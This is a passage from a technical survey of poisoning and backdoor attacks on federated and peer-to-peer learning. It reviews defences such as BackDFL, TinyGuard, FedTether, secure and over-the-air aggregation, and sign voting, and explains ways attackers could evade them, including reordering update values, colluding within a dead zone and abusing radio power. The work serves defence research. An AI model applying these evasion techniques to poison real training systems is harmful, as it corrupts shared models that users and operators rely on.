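Calculating $\Phi_T$ requires no training, so an attacker can compare many sets of devices with little computation. Gabrielli and Tolomei's method adds one device at a time, choosing the one that raises $\Phi_T$ most, and then swaps devices for as long as doing so raises $\Phi_T$ further. They tested it on MNIST with 50 devices, five of them malicious, over 30 rounds. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points under an attack that pushes all malicious models the same way, and the backdoor success rate in per cent.

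| Network | Accuracy loss, random placement | Accuracy loss, chosen placement | Backdoor, random placement | Backdoor, most-linked devices | Backdoor, chosen placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight groups joined in a ring | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Tight groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| A few devices with many links | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 49.6 | 59.5 |
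| Loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 56.0 | 64.7 |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 50.4 | 60.6 |
| Links between nearby devices | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 29.3 | 48.9 |

The placement of malicious devices made little difference in networks where all devices had similar positions, but a large difference where some were much better connected than others. The network in the last row most resembles a radio network. In it, taking over the devices with the most links was no more effective than choosing devices at random, perhaps because the most connected devices tend to be close together and reach the same neighbours.

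How safe a defence looked also depended on which devices were malicious. In BALANCE, a peer-to-peer defence from 2024, each device rejects any model that differs too much from its own. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated the defence's original set-up with 20 devices, four of them malicious. With the malicious devices in their original positions, a backdoor succeeded on 39.2% of trigger images in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. When they changed only which devices were malicious, the rates rose to 99.8% and 82.4%.

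The ring's shape helps explain this. In a ring of 20, four attackers side by side leave some honest devices eight links from the nearest attacker, while four evenly spaced attackers leave none more than two links away. BALANCE's limit was also loose. It accepted models up to 1.5 times the length of the device's own model away at the start and about 0.9 times at the end, which leaves plenty of room for a backdoor.

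The attacker in these experiments knows the whole network and can take over any device in it. All devices hold similar data, and the network never changes. An attack would be harder to plan against a fleet of moving cars, whose connections change, than against a set of fixed cameras.

### The BackDFL benchmark

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compared 13 defences against backdoors in peer-to-peer training. The default network had 20 devices, three of them malicious, and each device had ten neighbours. Unlike Gabrielli and Tolomei's attacker, this one did not know the network's layout. The benchmark reports the success rate on the honest device where the backdoor worked best, so its figures are higher than averages over all devices would be.

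Some defences that worked with a server failed without one. On movement data from smartphones, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a similarity-based defence called SPP held the Neurotoxin backdoor's success rate to about 16% to 21% when a server ran them. When each device ran its own defence, the success rate rose to almost 100% with SPP and DeepSight, and Multi-Krum and FLAME also became less reliable.

Bouchiha and colleagues attribute these failures to the small number of models each device can compare and to gradual contamination. Once a device's own model contains part of the backdoor, malicious models look more normal by comparison. Local majorities of attackers can't explain the failures in the default network, where at most three of a device's ten neighbours were malicious.

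The next table shows the percentage success rate of IBA, the attack with trained triggers that also did best in BackFed. ABALANCE is Bouchiha and colleagues' own variant of BALANCE, which adjusts the distance limit based on the models a device receives. UBAR is an older peer-to-peer defence that tests neighbours' models before accepting them.

| Defence | Traffic signs, similar data | Traffic signs, differing data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, differing data |
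|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 66.7 | 66.4 | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 4.6 | 84.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 |
| FLAME | 10.0 | 67.9 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
| SPP | 29.1 | 39.7 | 94.5 | 93.8 |
| BALANCE | 46.5 | 57.1 | 72.7 | 85.7 |
| ABALANCE | 8.2 | 37.0 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| UBAR | 4.6 | 40.2 | 72.3 | 80.7 |

On traffic signs, Multi-Krum was one of the best defences when devices had similar data but the worst when their data differed. UBAR held up better, but with differing data its least accurate honest device classified only 80% to 83% of signs correctly, compared with about 94% under the trimmed mean.

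On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded on at least 68% of images against every defence. Poisoning may not account for all of these successes, because Dao and colleagues had found that optimised triggers fooled a clean model on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 images.

Bouchiha and colleagues also varied the network, using the movement data and Neurotoxin. Without a defence, the attack's peak success rate ranged from 65% among 50 devices with ten neighbours each to 98% in a ring. The trimmed mean removed the backdoor at once in every network except a small-world one, where a few long links connect distant neighbourhoods. Norm clipping failed in the small-world network and three others, but the ring recovered after 24 rounds. Only ABALANCE and UBAR suppressed the backdoor in all six networks. The movement data and Neurotoxin are an easy test, so these two successes don't carry over to harder tasks such as CIFAR-10.

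### TinyGuard and the cost of comparing updates

A server that takes a plain average can add each update to a running total and then delete it, but one that takes a median or runs Krum needs all the updates at once. For 50 clients and the network with 1.66 million weights mentioned earlier, that means storing about 332 MB instead of 6.6 MB. The server could compute the median a few weights at a time, but it would still have to keep the updates somewhere.

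In training with a central server, the server runs aggregation rules such as Krum and the median, so the choice between them doesn't affect the clients' battery use. Clients use more energy if a defence makes them train on extra examples or send more data. In peer-to-peer training, every device has to run the defence itself.

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) reduces the server's work by comparing short summaries of updates. Each summary, or fingerprint, includes the update's length, the sum of its absolute values, its largest value, each layer's share of the length, and the mean, variance and skewness of its values. It also includes how many values are close to zero and how much of the total the largest ones account for. The server finds the median fingerprint, drops clients whose fingerprints are unusually far from it and averages the remaining updates. This takes on the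 order of $dn$ operations, compared with $dn^2$ for Krum.

The simulation had 50 clients with differing data, and 20% of them were malicious in the main comparison. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over four attacks: random noise, reversed signs, updates enlarged fivefold and mislabelled data. ViT-Lite and ViT-Small are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

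| Model and data | TinyGuard | Krum | Trimmed mean | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 96.7 | 75.8 | 95.9 | 86.1 |
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 79.0 | 49.5 | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-Lite, MNIST | 74.9 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| ViT-Lite, Fashion-MNIST | 73.6 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| ViT-Small with LoRA, Fashion-MNIST | 69.9 | 63.5 | 70.4 | 54.7 |

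TinyGuard outperformed Krum throughout but did worse than the trimmed mean on all three transformer tests. The trimmed mean is also a fairer baseline than Krum for comparing computation, since its work grows only slightly faster than $dn$.

TinyGuard's results against reversed signs are inconsistent. Its accuracy on MNIST under this attack is 95.3% in the main comparison but 67.8% in a later test, although both tests have 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. In the later tests, the paper reports a detection precision of about 0.80 regardless of the threshold, the number of clients or the differences in their data. When 20% of clients are malicious, a detector that flags nobody classifies 80% of clients correctly. If the reported "precision" is really the share of clients classified correctly, TinyGuard may have missed this attack entirely.

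This is plausible because reversing an update's signs changes only two features in its fingerprint, the mean and the skewness. The paper's formulas do not put the features on a common scale, so a large feature such as the sum of absolute values can outweigh these two.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the fingerprint and tries to match it. They found that the attacker could match it closely or push in a harmful direction, but not both, and concluded that doing both is mathematically impossible. But an attacker can do both by reordering the values in an honest update. For example, if the honest update to one layer is (3, −1, 2, −2), the attacker can send (−2, 2, −1, 3). Every feature in the fingerprint stays the same, but the update now points almost directly against the honest one, with a cosine similarity of −0.89. The researchers' search presumably missed such solutions.

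The paper reports that TinyGuard nearly halved total training time, but that the methods took about equally long in some tests with the small network. With TinyGuard, a simulation took 1,003 seconds for 50 clients and 4,146 seconds for 150. These times include training all the simulated clients on the same system, so they don't show how long the defence would take on a gateway or roadside unit.

### FedTether and its dead zone

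A rule that always discards or down-weights some clients costs accuracy when nobody is attacking. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, tries to avoid this with a defence that leaves the average alone unless an update is clearly abnormal. The server computes the coordinate-wise median $m$ of the updates and each client's squared distance from it, $e_i = \|\Delta_i - m\|^2$. It then computes

$$z_i = \frac{e_i - \operatorname{median}(e)}{s}, \qquad \gamma_i = e^{-\beta \max(0,\; z_i - \tau)}$$

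and multiplies each client's usual weight by $\gamma_i$. The scale $s$ measures how much the squared distances vary, and Al-Masri sets $\tau = 3$ and, in the simpler version, $\beta = 2$. Clients with $z_i$ below 3 are in the "dead zone" and keep their full weight. If all clients are in it, the result is exactly the FedAvg average.

In the earlier example with five honest updates between 0.9 and 1.2 and two malicious updates of −10, the median is 1.0. The honest client that sent 1.2 has a $z$ of about 2 and keeps its full weight. The two malicious clients have a $z$ of about 8,000, so their weight falls to nearly zero. The result is 1.04, which is the average of the five honest updates.

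Al-Masri simulated ten clients with differing data, three of them malicious. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | ALIE | Reversed signs | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68.1 | 55.1 | 9.4 |
| Median | 49.2 | 46.9 | 71.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 | 47.2 | 9.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 | 55.2 | 72.6 |
| Geometric median | 60.9 | 60.2 | 72.6 |
| FedTether, fixed $\beta$ | 68.5 | 60.0 | 72.4 |

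FedTether was the only rule at or near the top in every column. But it did no better than plain averaging against ALIE, which suggests that it had little effect there. The ALIE attackers in this test did not coordinate or observe other clients' updates, so the attack was milder than the original.

The trimmed mean's collapse under random noise is also suspicious. With three malicious clients, dropping the three highest and three lowest values would always give a mean within the range of the honest clients' values, so the version tested here probably dropped fewer.

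FedTether also did well in a larger simulation with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, in which the server sampled 20 clients per round. Under ALIE, its accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 61.2% for the average, 51.0% for the trimmed mean and 22.5% for Multi-Krum.

Colluding attackers could exploit the dead zone. The scale $s$ is never less than half the median of the squared distances, so an update about 1.6 times as far from the median as a typical client's always keeps its full weight. If three of ten clients sent updates at that distance in the same direction, they would move the average by almost half the typical distance in every round. The Min-Max attack is based on this idea. Al-Masri argues that the harm from a single attacker inside the dead zone is bounded, and leaves colluding and adaptive attackers to future work.

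### Late and missing updates

An honest device with a poor connection can look like an attacker. Suppose the best value for a weight is 1, and each client's update covers half of the remaining distance. When the weight is 0, a client computes an update of +0.5 but loses its connection before sending it. By the time the update arrives, other clients have moved the weight to 0.9 and are sending updates of +0.05, so the late update is ten times as large as theirs. If the weight had overshot to 1.1, the late update would also have the opposite sign to theirs, and FLTrust would probably ignore it.

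The server has good reason to discount an out-of-date update, but it would be a mistake to treat the client that sent it as malicious. A reputation score that penalizes clients for such updates could exclude everyone in an area with poor coverage, and the model would lose whatever it could have learned from their data.

Servers often set a deadline for updates, but this can raise the attackers' share because malicious clients can skip the training and always report on time. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and 40 honest ones miss the deadline, a third of the remaining 60 are malicious. Bulyan can tolerate 20 malicious clients among 100 but only 14 among 60. An attacker who can jam radio links or flood a network with traffic could make honest clients miss the deadline.

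In asynchronous training, the server applies updates as they arrive instead of waiting for a round to finish. Slow devices don't hold up fast ones, but the server may have no other updates to compare a new one with. Devices that send updates more often also have more influence on the model. If nine honest devices each send an update every 30 seconds and one malicious device sends one every second, the malicious device sends 30 of every 39 updates, or 77%. The server can prevent this by limiting how often it counts updates from each device. It can also collect updates from several devices and apply a robust rule to the batch, though updates in a batch may start from different versions of the model, which makes honest ones differ more.

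FedTether's larger simulation left clients out at random but did not delay any updates. Al-Masri leaves slow clients, or stragglers, and testing on physical devices to future work.

### Measurements on real equipment

TinyGuard and FedTether are designed for small devices or edge networks, but their experiments were simulations. BackDFL's experiments were also simulated, on two data-centre graphics cards. Sheikhi and colleagues recorded traffic on a real 5G network to test their reputation method, but they simulated the clients that learned from it.

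Alqattan tested a system for detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, on an edge server with a four-core Intel i5 processor. Training its three small neural networks took 24 to 29 seconds, and classifying one traffic flow took about 16 milliseconds. The system does not use federated learning, so these figures show only that such a server can train and run small models quickly.

A master's thesis, *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption*, tested defences for drone swarms on AERPAW, a testbed for wireless and drone research. The drones resisted poisoned data through adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training data. Accuracy under poisoning was as high as 91.1%. However, CPU usage rose by as much as 233% when the drones were active, and on a battery-powered drone the extra computing leaves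 less energy for flight.

The thesis also covered attacks on the network itself, such as flooding it with traffic. Its defences cut the training delay from 426 to 180 seconds and kept packet loss below 12% and model accuracy above 95%. Limiting the rate of traffic restored up to 89% of throughput. Anycast, which lets several servers share one address so traffic can move to another if one is overloaded, restored 71%. The defences added 4.2 gigabits per second of traffic, which a wired network might carry but a typical drone's radio link could not.

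## Experiments in which the server sees only the sum of updates

Nearly every defence described so far compares one client's update with another's or tests each client's model separately. Secure aggregation and over-the-air aggregation, two techniques that suit edge networks, make this impossible because the server receives only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation hides individual updates to protect clients' privacy, while over-the-air aggregation adds them up as radio signals before they reach the server. The server can compute a plain average from the sum, but not a median.

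### Masks that cancel

In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 for one weight. Clients 1 and 2 share the number 5, clients 1 and 3 share −3, and clients 2 and 3 share 8. They send

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{client 1:}\quad & 0.9 + 5 - 3 = 2.9\\
\text{client 2:}\quad & 1.0 - 5 + 8 = 4.0\\
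\text{client 3:}\quad & 1.2 + 3 - 8 = -3.8
\end{aligned}$$

The three messages add up to the true total, 3.1. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in that range and reveals nothing by itself.

If client 3 loses its connection before sending, its masks stay in the total, and the server gets 6.9 instead of 1.9. Protocols therefore need a way to recover the masks of missing clients. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DSFL* that every client in Google's secure aggregation protocol also sets up a key with every other client, so the work grows with the square of the number of clients.

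A malicious client can easily exploit the masks. To contribute −10, client 3 sends −10 + 3 − 8 = −15. The server can't identify −15 as malicious because all masked values look random. The total, −8.1, may look strange, but it doesn't reveal which client caused this, and rejecting it would discard the honest updates too. A subtle attack such as ALIE wouldn't even make the total look strange.

### Signals that add up in the air

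In over-the-air aggregation, all devices transmit at once on the same frequency, so a round needs one time slot instead of one per device. If $x_k$ is the signal that device $k$ sends and $h_k$ is the channel gain, meaning how strongly the signal arrives, the server receives

$$y = \sum_k h_k x_k + z, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|x_k\|^2 \leq P$$

where $z$ is noise in the receiver and $P$ is the limit on each device's average power. Nearby devices would count for more than distant ones, so devices have to adjust their signals. In the scheme that Sifaou and Li (2022), in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, adopted, device $k$ sends

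$$x_k = \rho\,\frac{h_{\min}}{h_k}\,\Delta_k, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad y = \rho\, h_{\min} \sum_k \Delta_k + z$$

Here $h_{\min}$ is the weakest gain allowed, and devices with weaker gains sit out the round. The factor $\rho$ keeps the device with the longest update within its power limit. The server divides $y$ by $\rho h_{\min}$ and by the number of devices to get the average update plus some noise. (Devices also correct the phase of their signals so that the waves line up.)

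This works only if every device scales its signal honestly. Power is proportional to the square of a signal's amplitude, so a device that transmits with 100 times the permitted power counts as ten devices. An attacker may not need to exceed the power limit. A device whose gain is four times $h_{\min}$ should transmit at a quarter of the full amplitude, so it counts as four devices if it transmits at full amplitude. The receiver also adds up whatever arrives on its frequency, so an attacker with a radio might not have to enrol in training. Secure aggregation is safer in this respect because outsiders have no keys.

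Sifaou and Li mention an earlier defence in which all clients transmit at maximum power so that attackers can't drown them out. However, this gives honest devices with good connections more influence on the model than those far from the receiver.

### One sum per group

The server can regain some ability to compare updates by collecting several sums, each from a different group of clients. In Sifaou and Li's method, the server randomly divides the clients into $G$ groups each round, gives each group its own time slot, and takes the geometric median of the group averages. This is similar to bucketing, except that the server never sees the individual updates in a bucket. Secure aggregation can work the same way if clients share masks only within their group.

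One malicious client can spoil its whole group, so the method requires fewer than $G/2$ attackers, where $G$ is the number of groups. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, the server needs at least 21 groups of four or five clients. Even if every attacker is in a different group, 11 groups contain no attacker. With 20 groups of five, the attackers would spoil exactly half of the groups in about 10% of rounds. With ten groups of ten, they would spoil six or seven groups in a typical round.

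A round then takes 21 time slots instead of one, still far fewer than the 100 needed to send every update separately. Clients in later groups can use the wait to train for longer. Receiver noise is a bigger drawback. The server divides the noise in each slot by about five clients instead of 100, so each group average is about 20 times as noisy as a single average over everyone. The geometric median reduces this noise, but the result is still more than four times as noisy as the single average.

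For strongly convex losses and one gradient step per round, Sifaou and Li proved that the model approaches the best weights at a steady rate until its error reaches a floor set by the noise and the number of attackers. They add a resampling step before the geometric median when clients' data differ, to make the group averages more alike. They assume that every client knows its channel gain exactly.

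The requirement of 21 groups also assumes that malicious devices transmit only in their own slots. A device that transmits with too much power in its own slot ruins one group, but if it does so in every slot, it can ruin all 21 by itself. Under secure aggregation this can't happen as long as the server accepts only one message from each client, for that client's own group.

Smaller groups provide somewhat less privacy. The server learns the sum of five updates instead of 100, and if four members of a group collude with it, they can subtract their own updates to reveal the fifth. Regrouping clients between rounds leaks a little more information. If clients A, B and C form a group in one round and A, B and D in the next, and A's and B's updates have barely changed, the difference between the two sums is roughly the difference between C's update and D's.

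Suspected attackers can also be grouped together instead of being spread across random groups. Ten attackers would fit into two groups of five, leaving the other 18 groups without attackers. *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (2025) describes a method that concentrates attackers in this way by clustering devices one after another. In its simulations, accuracy fell only slightly as the number of malicious devices grew. Under a sign-reversal attack on MNIST, reducing the devices' transmission power also lowered accuracy less with this method than with random clustering.

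*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead uses Weiszfeld's algorithm to compute a geometric median over the air. Each step is a weighted average, which the server can get by dividing one sum by another, and radio signals naturally add together. But the weights depend on each update's distance from the server's current guess. If clients calculate their own weights, a malicious one can claim any weight.

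Robust aggregation rules for over-the-air computation are still mostly proposals. The review *Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025) lists the median and trimmed mean as future research, because the channel by itself can only add updates. *Learned Digital Codes for Over-the-Air Computation in Federated Edge Learning* (2025) presents a formulation that allows a trimmed mean or a majority vote, but it is meant for faulty hardware, not attackers.

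### Two servers that do not collude

A client can also split its update between two servers. It draws a random number $\zeta$ and sends $\Delta + \zeta$ to one server and $\Delta - \zeta$ to the other. With an update of 1.0 and a random number of 13.7, the shares are 14.7 and −12.7. Neither share reveals much about the update on its own, but their average is 1.0. The servers can add up their shares separately and combine only the totals, and no client needs a key for any other client. Privacy depends on the two servers never comparing individual shares.

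Privacy can also depend on what the servers send each other to find attackers. In an older scheme called LSFL, server B sends server A a number for each client, which is half of the client's share at B, minus the average model. Herath and colleagues showed that server A can recover every client's update if one dishonest client tells A its share at B. Suppose the average is 1.1 and the dishonest client's share at B is −4. Server A receives −3.1 for this client and −7.45 for the client in the example above. It doubles the difference to get −8.7, then adds −4 to get −12.7, which is the other client's share at B. Server A already has that client's other share, 14.7, so it can calculate that the update was 1.0.

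In the proposed replacement, DSFL, one server forms overlapping groups of about three clients, and the other computes how far each group's average model lies from the overall average. A client's score is the sum of its groups' distances. The servers keep the clients whose scores are closest to the median and average their models. The other clients lose credit, and a client that runs out has to leave.

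The overlapping groups can expose individual clients' updates, which they were meant to hide. In the paper's example with ten clients, one group consists of clients 1, 6 and 8, and another of clients 1, 6 and 9. Subtracting one group's sum from the other's gives the difference between the updates of clients 8 and 9. If client 9 colludes with the server that sees the group sums, the server can work out client 8's update exactly.

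The table shows percentage accuracy when 20% of clients are malicious. These clients trained on wrong labels and reversed their updates. ELSA is another two-server scheme, in which clients also prove that their inputs lie within a permitted range.

| Method | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, differing data | CIFAR-100, similar data | CIFAR-100, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 52.6 | 55.2 | 8.9 | 28.1 |
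| Secure aggregation | 53.4 | 56.2 | 9.0 | 29.3 |
| Median | 70.8 | 76.6 | 52.2 | 57.0 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 96.1 | 94.7 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| ELSA | 97.0 | 94.3 | 67.3 | 56.9 |
| LSFL | 97.5 | 95.3 | 69.1 | 59.6 |
| DSFL | 97.2 | 95.1 | 68.6 | 61.2 |

Secure aggregation did about as badly as plain averaging, as expected, because both compute the same average. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers without decrypting them, also computes that average unless something filters the updates, yet it scored 43 points more than plain averaging on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't explain this difference. LSFL also beat DSFL in three of these four columns, although the paper claims that DSFL consistently beats the other methods.

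In a test with ten clients, a round of DSFL took 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 KB of traffic. Plain averaging took 22.4 milliseconds and 512 KB, and homomorphic encryption took about one second and 13.2 MB. The doubling of traffic relative to plain averaging makes sense, since each client sends two shares. The absolute traffic figures are harder to believe, because one layer of the smaller of the two networks in the experiments has about 1.2 million weights, which take up 4.7 MB at the usual four bytes each.

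### Proofs that an update is short enough

Norm clipping treats each update separately, so it doesn't require comparing clients. Under secure aggregation the server can't measure an update's length, but the client can prove that it is within the cap. The client first sends a commitment, an encoding that fixes the update without revealing it. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update's length is within the cap and reveals nothing else about the update. The protocol also has to ensure that the committed update is the one that enters the sum.

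In principle, proving that an update is within a length limit gives up almost no privacy, but it requires extra computation on the device. *TIERSECAGG*, the paper on hierarchical training by voting, describes such proofs as a layer on top of secure aggregation. Some proofs limit each value in the update instead of its overall length, which is looser because many small changes can still add up to a long update.

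A norm check stops attacks that depend on very large updates, such as model replacement, MPAF and loud random noise. It doesn't stop an attack that fits under the cap:

- A reversed update has exactly the same length as the original.
- A client that trains normally on mislabelled data, or copies an honest client, usually sends an update of ordinary length.
- ALIE and Min-Max updates stay within the spread of honest ones.
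- Backdoor attackers can limit their own updates during training, as they do with edge-case backdoors.

The results for norm clipping in the independent tests should therefore carry over. In those tests, norm clipping mostly contained untargeted attacks by a small share of clients and stopped single-round backdoors, but not backdoors planted over many rounds. ELSA's high accuracy in the DSFL comparison is unexpected, because a check on size alone would have let the reversed updates through. Either ELSA did more than check size or the comparison is unreliable.

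### Filtering encrypted updates

With ordinary encryption, whoever holds the key can read the whole message. Functional encryption lets the holder of a special key learn only one particular function of it. Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, uses this to filter models that the server can't read. For each layer of client $i$'s model $W_i$, the server learns only the projection onto the same layer of the shared model $W$:

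$$V_i = \frac{\langle W_i, W\rangle}{\|W\|}$$

A network with four layers gives four numbers per client. The server clusters the clients by these numbers and discards the cluster whose members agree least with one another. Every client, including those in the discarded cluster, then sends its part of a second key, which reveals only the average of the remaining models.

The privacy loss is small, at one number per layer in each round. But that number captures so little about a client's model that an attacker can easily evade the filter. Suppose a layer of the shared model has two weights, (3, 4). An unchanged model has a projection of 5. A model with weights (−37, 34) also has a projection of 5, because the change, (−40, 30), is at right angles to (3, 4). Every client knows the shared model, so a malicious one can make changes of any size in such directions and still get a normal score. Lu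 tested the method only against random noise and flipped labels.

The method did well against these attacks. In a test on MNIST in which clients held very different data, half of the 20 clients relabelled every 0 as a 4. The final model still classified about 70% of the 0s correctly, compared with almost none for all the other methods. Those methods kept an overall accuracy above 80%, so an operator who checked only that figure could have missed the attack.

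Encryption takes up much of the time. Training on MNIST took 28.7 hours, compared with 67.7 for ShieldFL, an older method that uses homomorphic encryption. Encrypting one model took 28.4 seconds. These figures are consistent if the totals count all 20 clients over 100 rounds. Encryption would then account for 15.8 hours and the clients' training for less than four, so each client would spend four times as long encrypting its model as training it, even on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Encryption would be much harder for a battery-powered sensor. The keys for the final average also contain terms that cancel only if every client sends its part, so losing a client's connection at that stage causes the same problem as a missing mask.

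### Votes on signs

Clients can also send less information. In sign voting, each client reports only whether each weight should rise or fall, and the server follows the majority. If two malicious clients want to send −10 and five honest clients want to send about 1, each client has one vote, so the malicious clients lose five to two. The server needs only the sum of the signs to decide the vote, so the method works with secure aggregation.

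Attackers can still swing close votes. If 80 honest clients split 49 to 31, 20 malicious clients can side with the minority and win 51 to 49. The attackers can therefore decide the vote on every weight where no more than 61% of honest clients agree. There are probably more such weights late in training, when gradients are small compared with their noise.

Sign voting also suits radio transmission. *Air-FedGA* (2025) describes an earlier system in which devices transmit one-bit values at the same time and the server decodes the majority. Each device is then limited to one vote only if its transmit power is limited, because a device that transmits at ten times the amplitude gets ten votes.

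The sum of the signs is an exact tally of the votes, so if five signs add up to 5, the server knows that every device voted +1. *TIERSECAGG* hides the tally as well. Each device splits its vote into pieces and gives one to every other device in its group. The devices then compute on the pieces, and the edge server learns only which side won. Error correction recovers the right answer if a few devices drop out or send corrupted pieces, but it can't detect a device that correctly splits the wrong number. Unless something else checks the votes, a device that enters −5 instead of −1 would outvote four honest neighbours that vote +1.

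The edge servers then hide their groups' results from the cloud with masks that cancel, and the cloud checks that the pieces they exchange are consistent. An edge server can still report the opposite of its group's result undetected, but this does limited harm. If eight of ten groups vote to raise a weight and two of their edge servers reverse their reports, the vote to raise it still passes six to four. If only six groups vote to raise it, two reversed reports could change the result.

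The paper simulated 30 clients in ten groups with movement data from smartphones. The next table shows percentage accuracy when some edge servers reversed their reports or sent inconsistent pieces.

| Malicious edge servers | Reversed reports | Inconsistent pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| 1 | 93.6 | 91.6 |
| 2 | 92.3 | 91.6 |
| 3 | 90.1 | 18.9 |

The protocol could correct inconsistent pieces from two edge servers. When three servers sent inconsistent pieces, it detected the problem and abandoned every round, so the model learned almost nothing. Accuracy would have been 90.1% without the check, so the check did far more damage than the attack. The paper proposes a fallback that identifies and excludes the responsible servers, but the experiments didn't use it.

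Keeping the votes secret also removes nearly all of the bandwidth savings from voting. With six groups of five devices and a model of 37,254 weights, the devices' traffic per round was 0.14 MB for open voting, 4.19 MB for secret voting and 4.47 MB for sending full updates. The edge servers added another 1.84 MB. The devices also have to prepare shared random numbers before each round, which takes about 40 MB more, plus another 54 MB in the default version. They can do this while they train, but a sensor on a slow link would still have to send its share of this data.

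Computation added little delay. For a model with 454,922 weights, each device needed 0.12 seconds per round and the cloud 0.28 seconds, or 2.4 seconds when it had errors to correct. The preparation took 3.3 seconds per group. Without attackers, voting was less accurate than federated averaging on the smartphone data (89.2% versus 93.6%) but slightly more accurate on MNIST (96.8% versus 95.5%).

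## Evidence from deployed systems

Google uses federated learning to train the models that suggest the next word and correct typing in Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, including speech recognition and keyboard features at Apple, training on medical records held by several hospitals, and fraud detection across banks. Shejwalkar and colleagues also mention WeBank, a Chinese online bank that used federated learning to predict credit risk.

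Operators describe most of their safeguards as protection for users' privacy, but some of these safeguards also limit what a malicious client can do.

### Averaging with a cap on each update

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule applications used in practice. Google and Apple still average updates, but they now cap the norm of each update first.

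*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes more than twenty Gboard models trained this way. At least 6,500 phones take part in each round. Each phone clips its update to a maximum length $C$, and the server adds random noise to the sum of the updates. The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of $7C$, so a phone that put its whole update into a single weight would shift that weight by only a seventh of the typical noise. Google now requires differential privacy for all new Gboard language models.

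Apple took a similar approach in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to choose which app should handle a request to a virtual assistant, such as a request to play music. In initial simulations of 500 rounds with clipping and noise, the model reached 85.2% accuracy with 10,000 devices per round and 83% with 1,000, compared with 85.6% for ordinary central training. When Ji and colleagues updated an existing model, training only its top layer worked better than training all of it. They chose this method to save bandwidth and help privacy, but it also leaves an attacker fewer weights to change.

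*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes an Apple system that tunes speech recognition settings by having devices test them on their own data. A malicious device in such a system could send false test results instead of a harmful update.

Averaging clipped updates is the same as norm clipping, which held up well against untargeted attacks in the production simulations, although a steady attack can still build up. Xu and colleagues chose a clipping norm of $C = 5$ for one Gboard model. If 0.1% of phones were malicious, about 6.5 of them would take part in a typical round, and together they could shift the average update by 0.005. Over 1,000 rounds in the same direction, these shifts would add up to 5, the maximum length of one phone's update, before the server applies its own step size. The noise largely cancels over that many rounds, so it wouldn't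 hide the shift.

### Limits that the phone enforces on itself

In the production simulations the server clipped the updates, but in Gboard the phone clips them. An attacker who has altered the phone's software can therefore skip the clipping, although it still limits a user who types nonsense into an unmodified phone. Xu and colleagues note that their privacy guarantee covers only well-behaved clients.

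The server could measure each update's length again, except under secure aggregation, which Google used for two of these models, English in the US and Spanish in Spain. Integers in that protocol wrap around at a limit large enough to hold the sum of the largest permitted values from every client in the round. By Xu and colleagues' formula, one phone that ignored the cap could therefore shift each number in the sum as far as all the honest phones together could.

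A timer on the phone also keeps it from taking part again for a set period, two to six days for most of the models. The timer is meant to strengthen the privacy guarantee, but it limits how often an attacker can use the same phone only if the attacker has not modified the software.

Both limits therefore depend on device attestation, in which protected hardware or software on a device produces evidence of what the device is running, and the server checks that evidence before accepting the device. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) explains that Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it couldn't identify them by user account. Instead, it used Android's attestation service to check that the phone and the app were genuine. Anonymity also makes it hard to keep a reputation score for each client.

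Attestation can exclude modified apps and fake clients, but it can't detect poisoned data on a genuine phone. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of content farms that use unmodified phones to steer a model, and say their design doesn't address this attack.

Intel's OpenFL, described by Daly and colleagues, runs training inside protected hardware on the clients, and the server checks which code ran (attestation) before it accepts an update. That would stop an attacker from altering updates, but every client needs a suitable processor. Attestation may be harder to arrange for sensors and cameras from many manufacturers.

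### Moving the training off the phone

Google's newest system changes what a malicious phone can send, because phones upload their encrypted training data once instead of computing updates. Google's servers do the training inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that the server's operator can't look into. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) had proposed this design. Since the data leave the phone, the system doesn't fit the usual definition of federated learning, and Google has proposed a broader one based on who controls the data and what others can learn from them.

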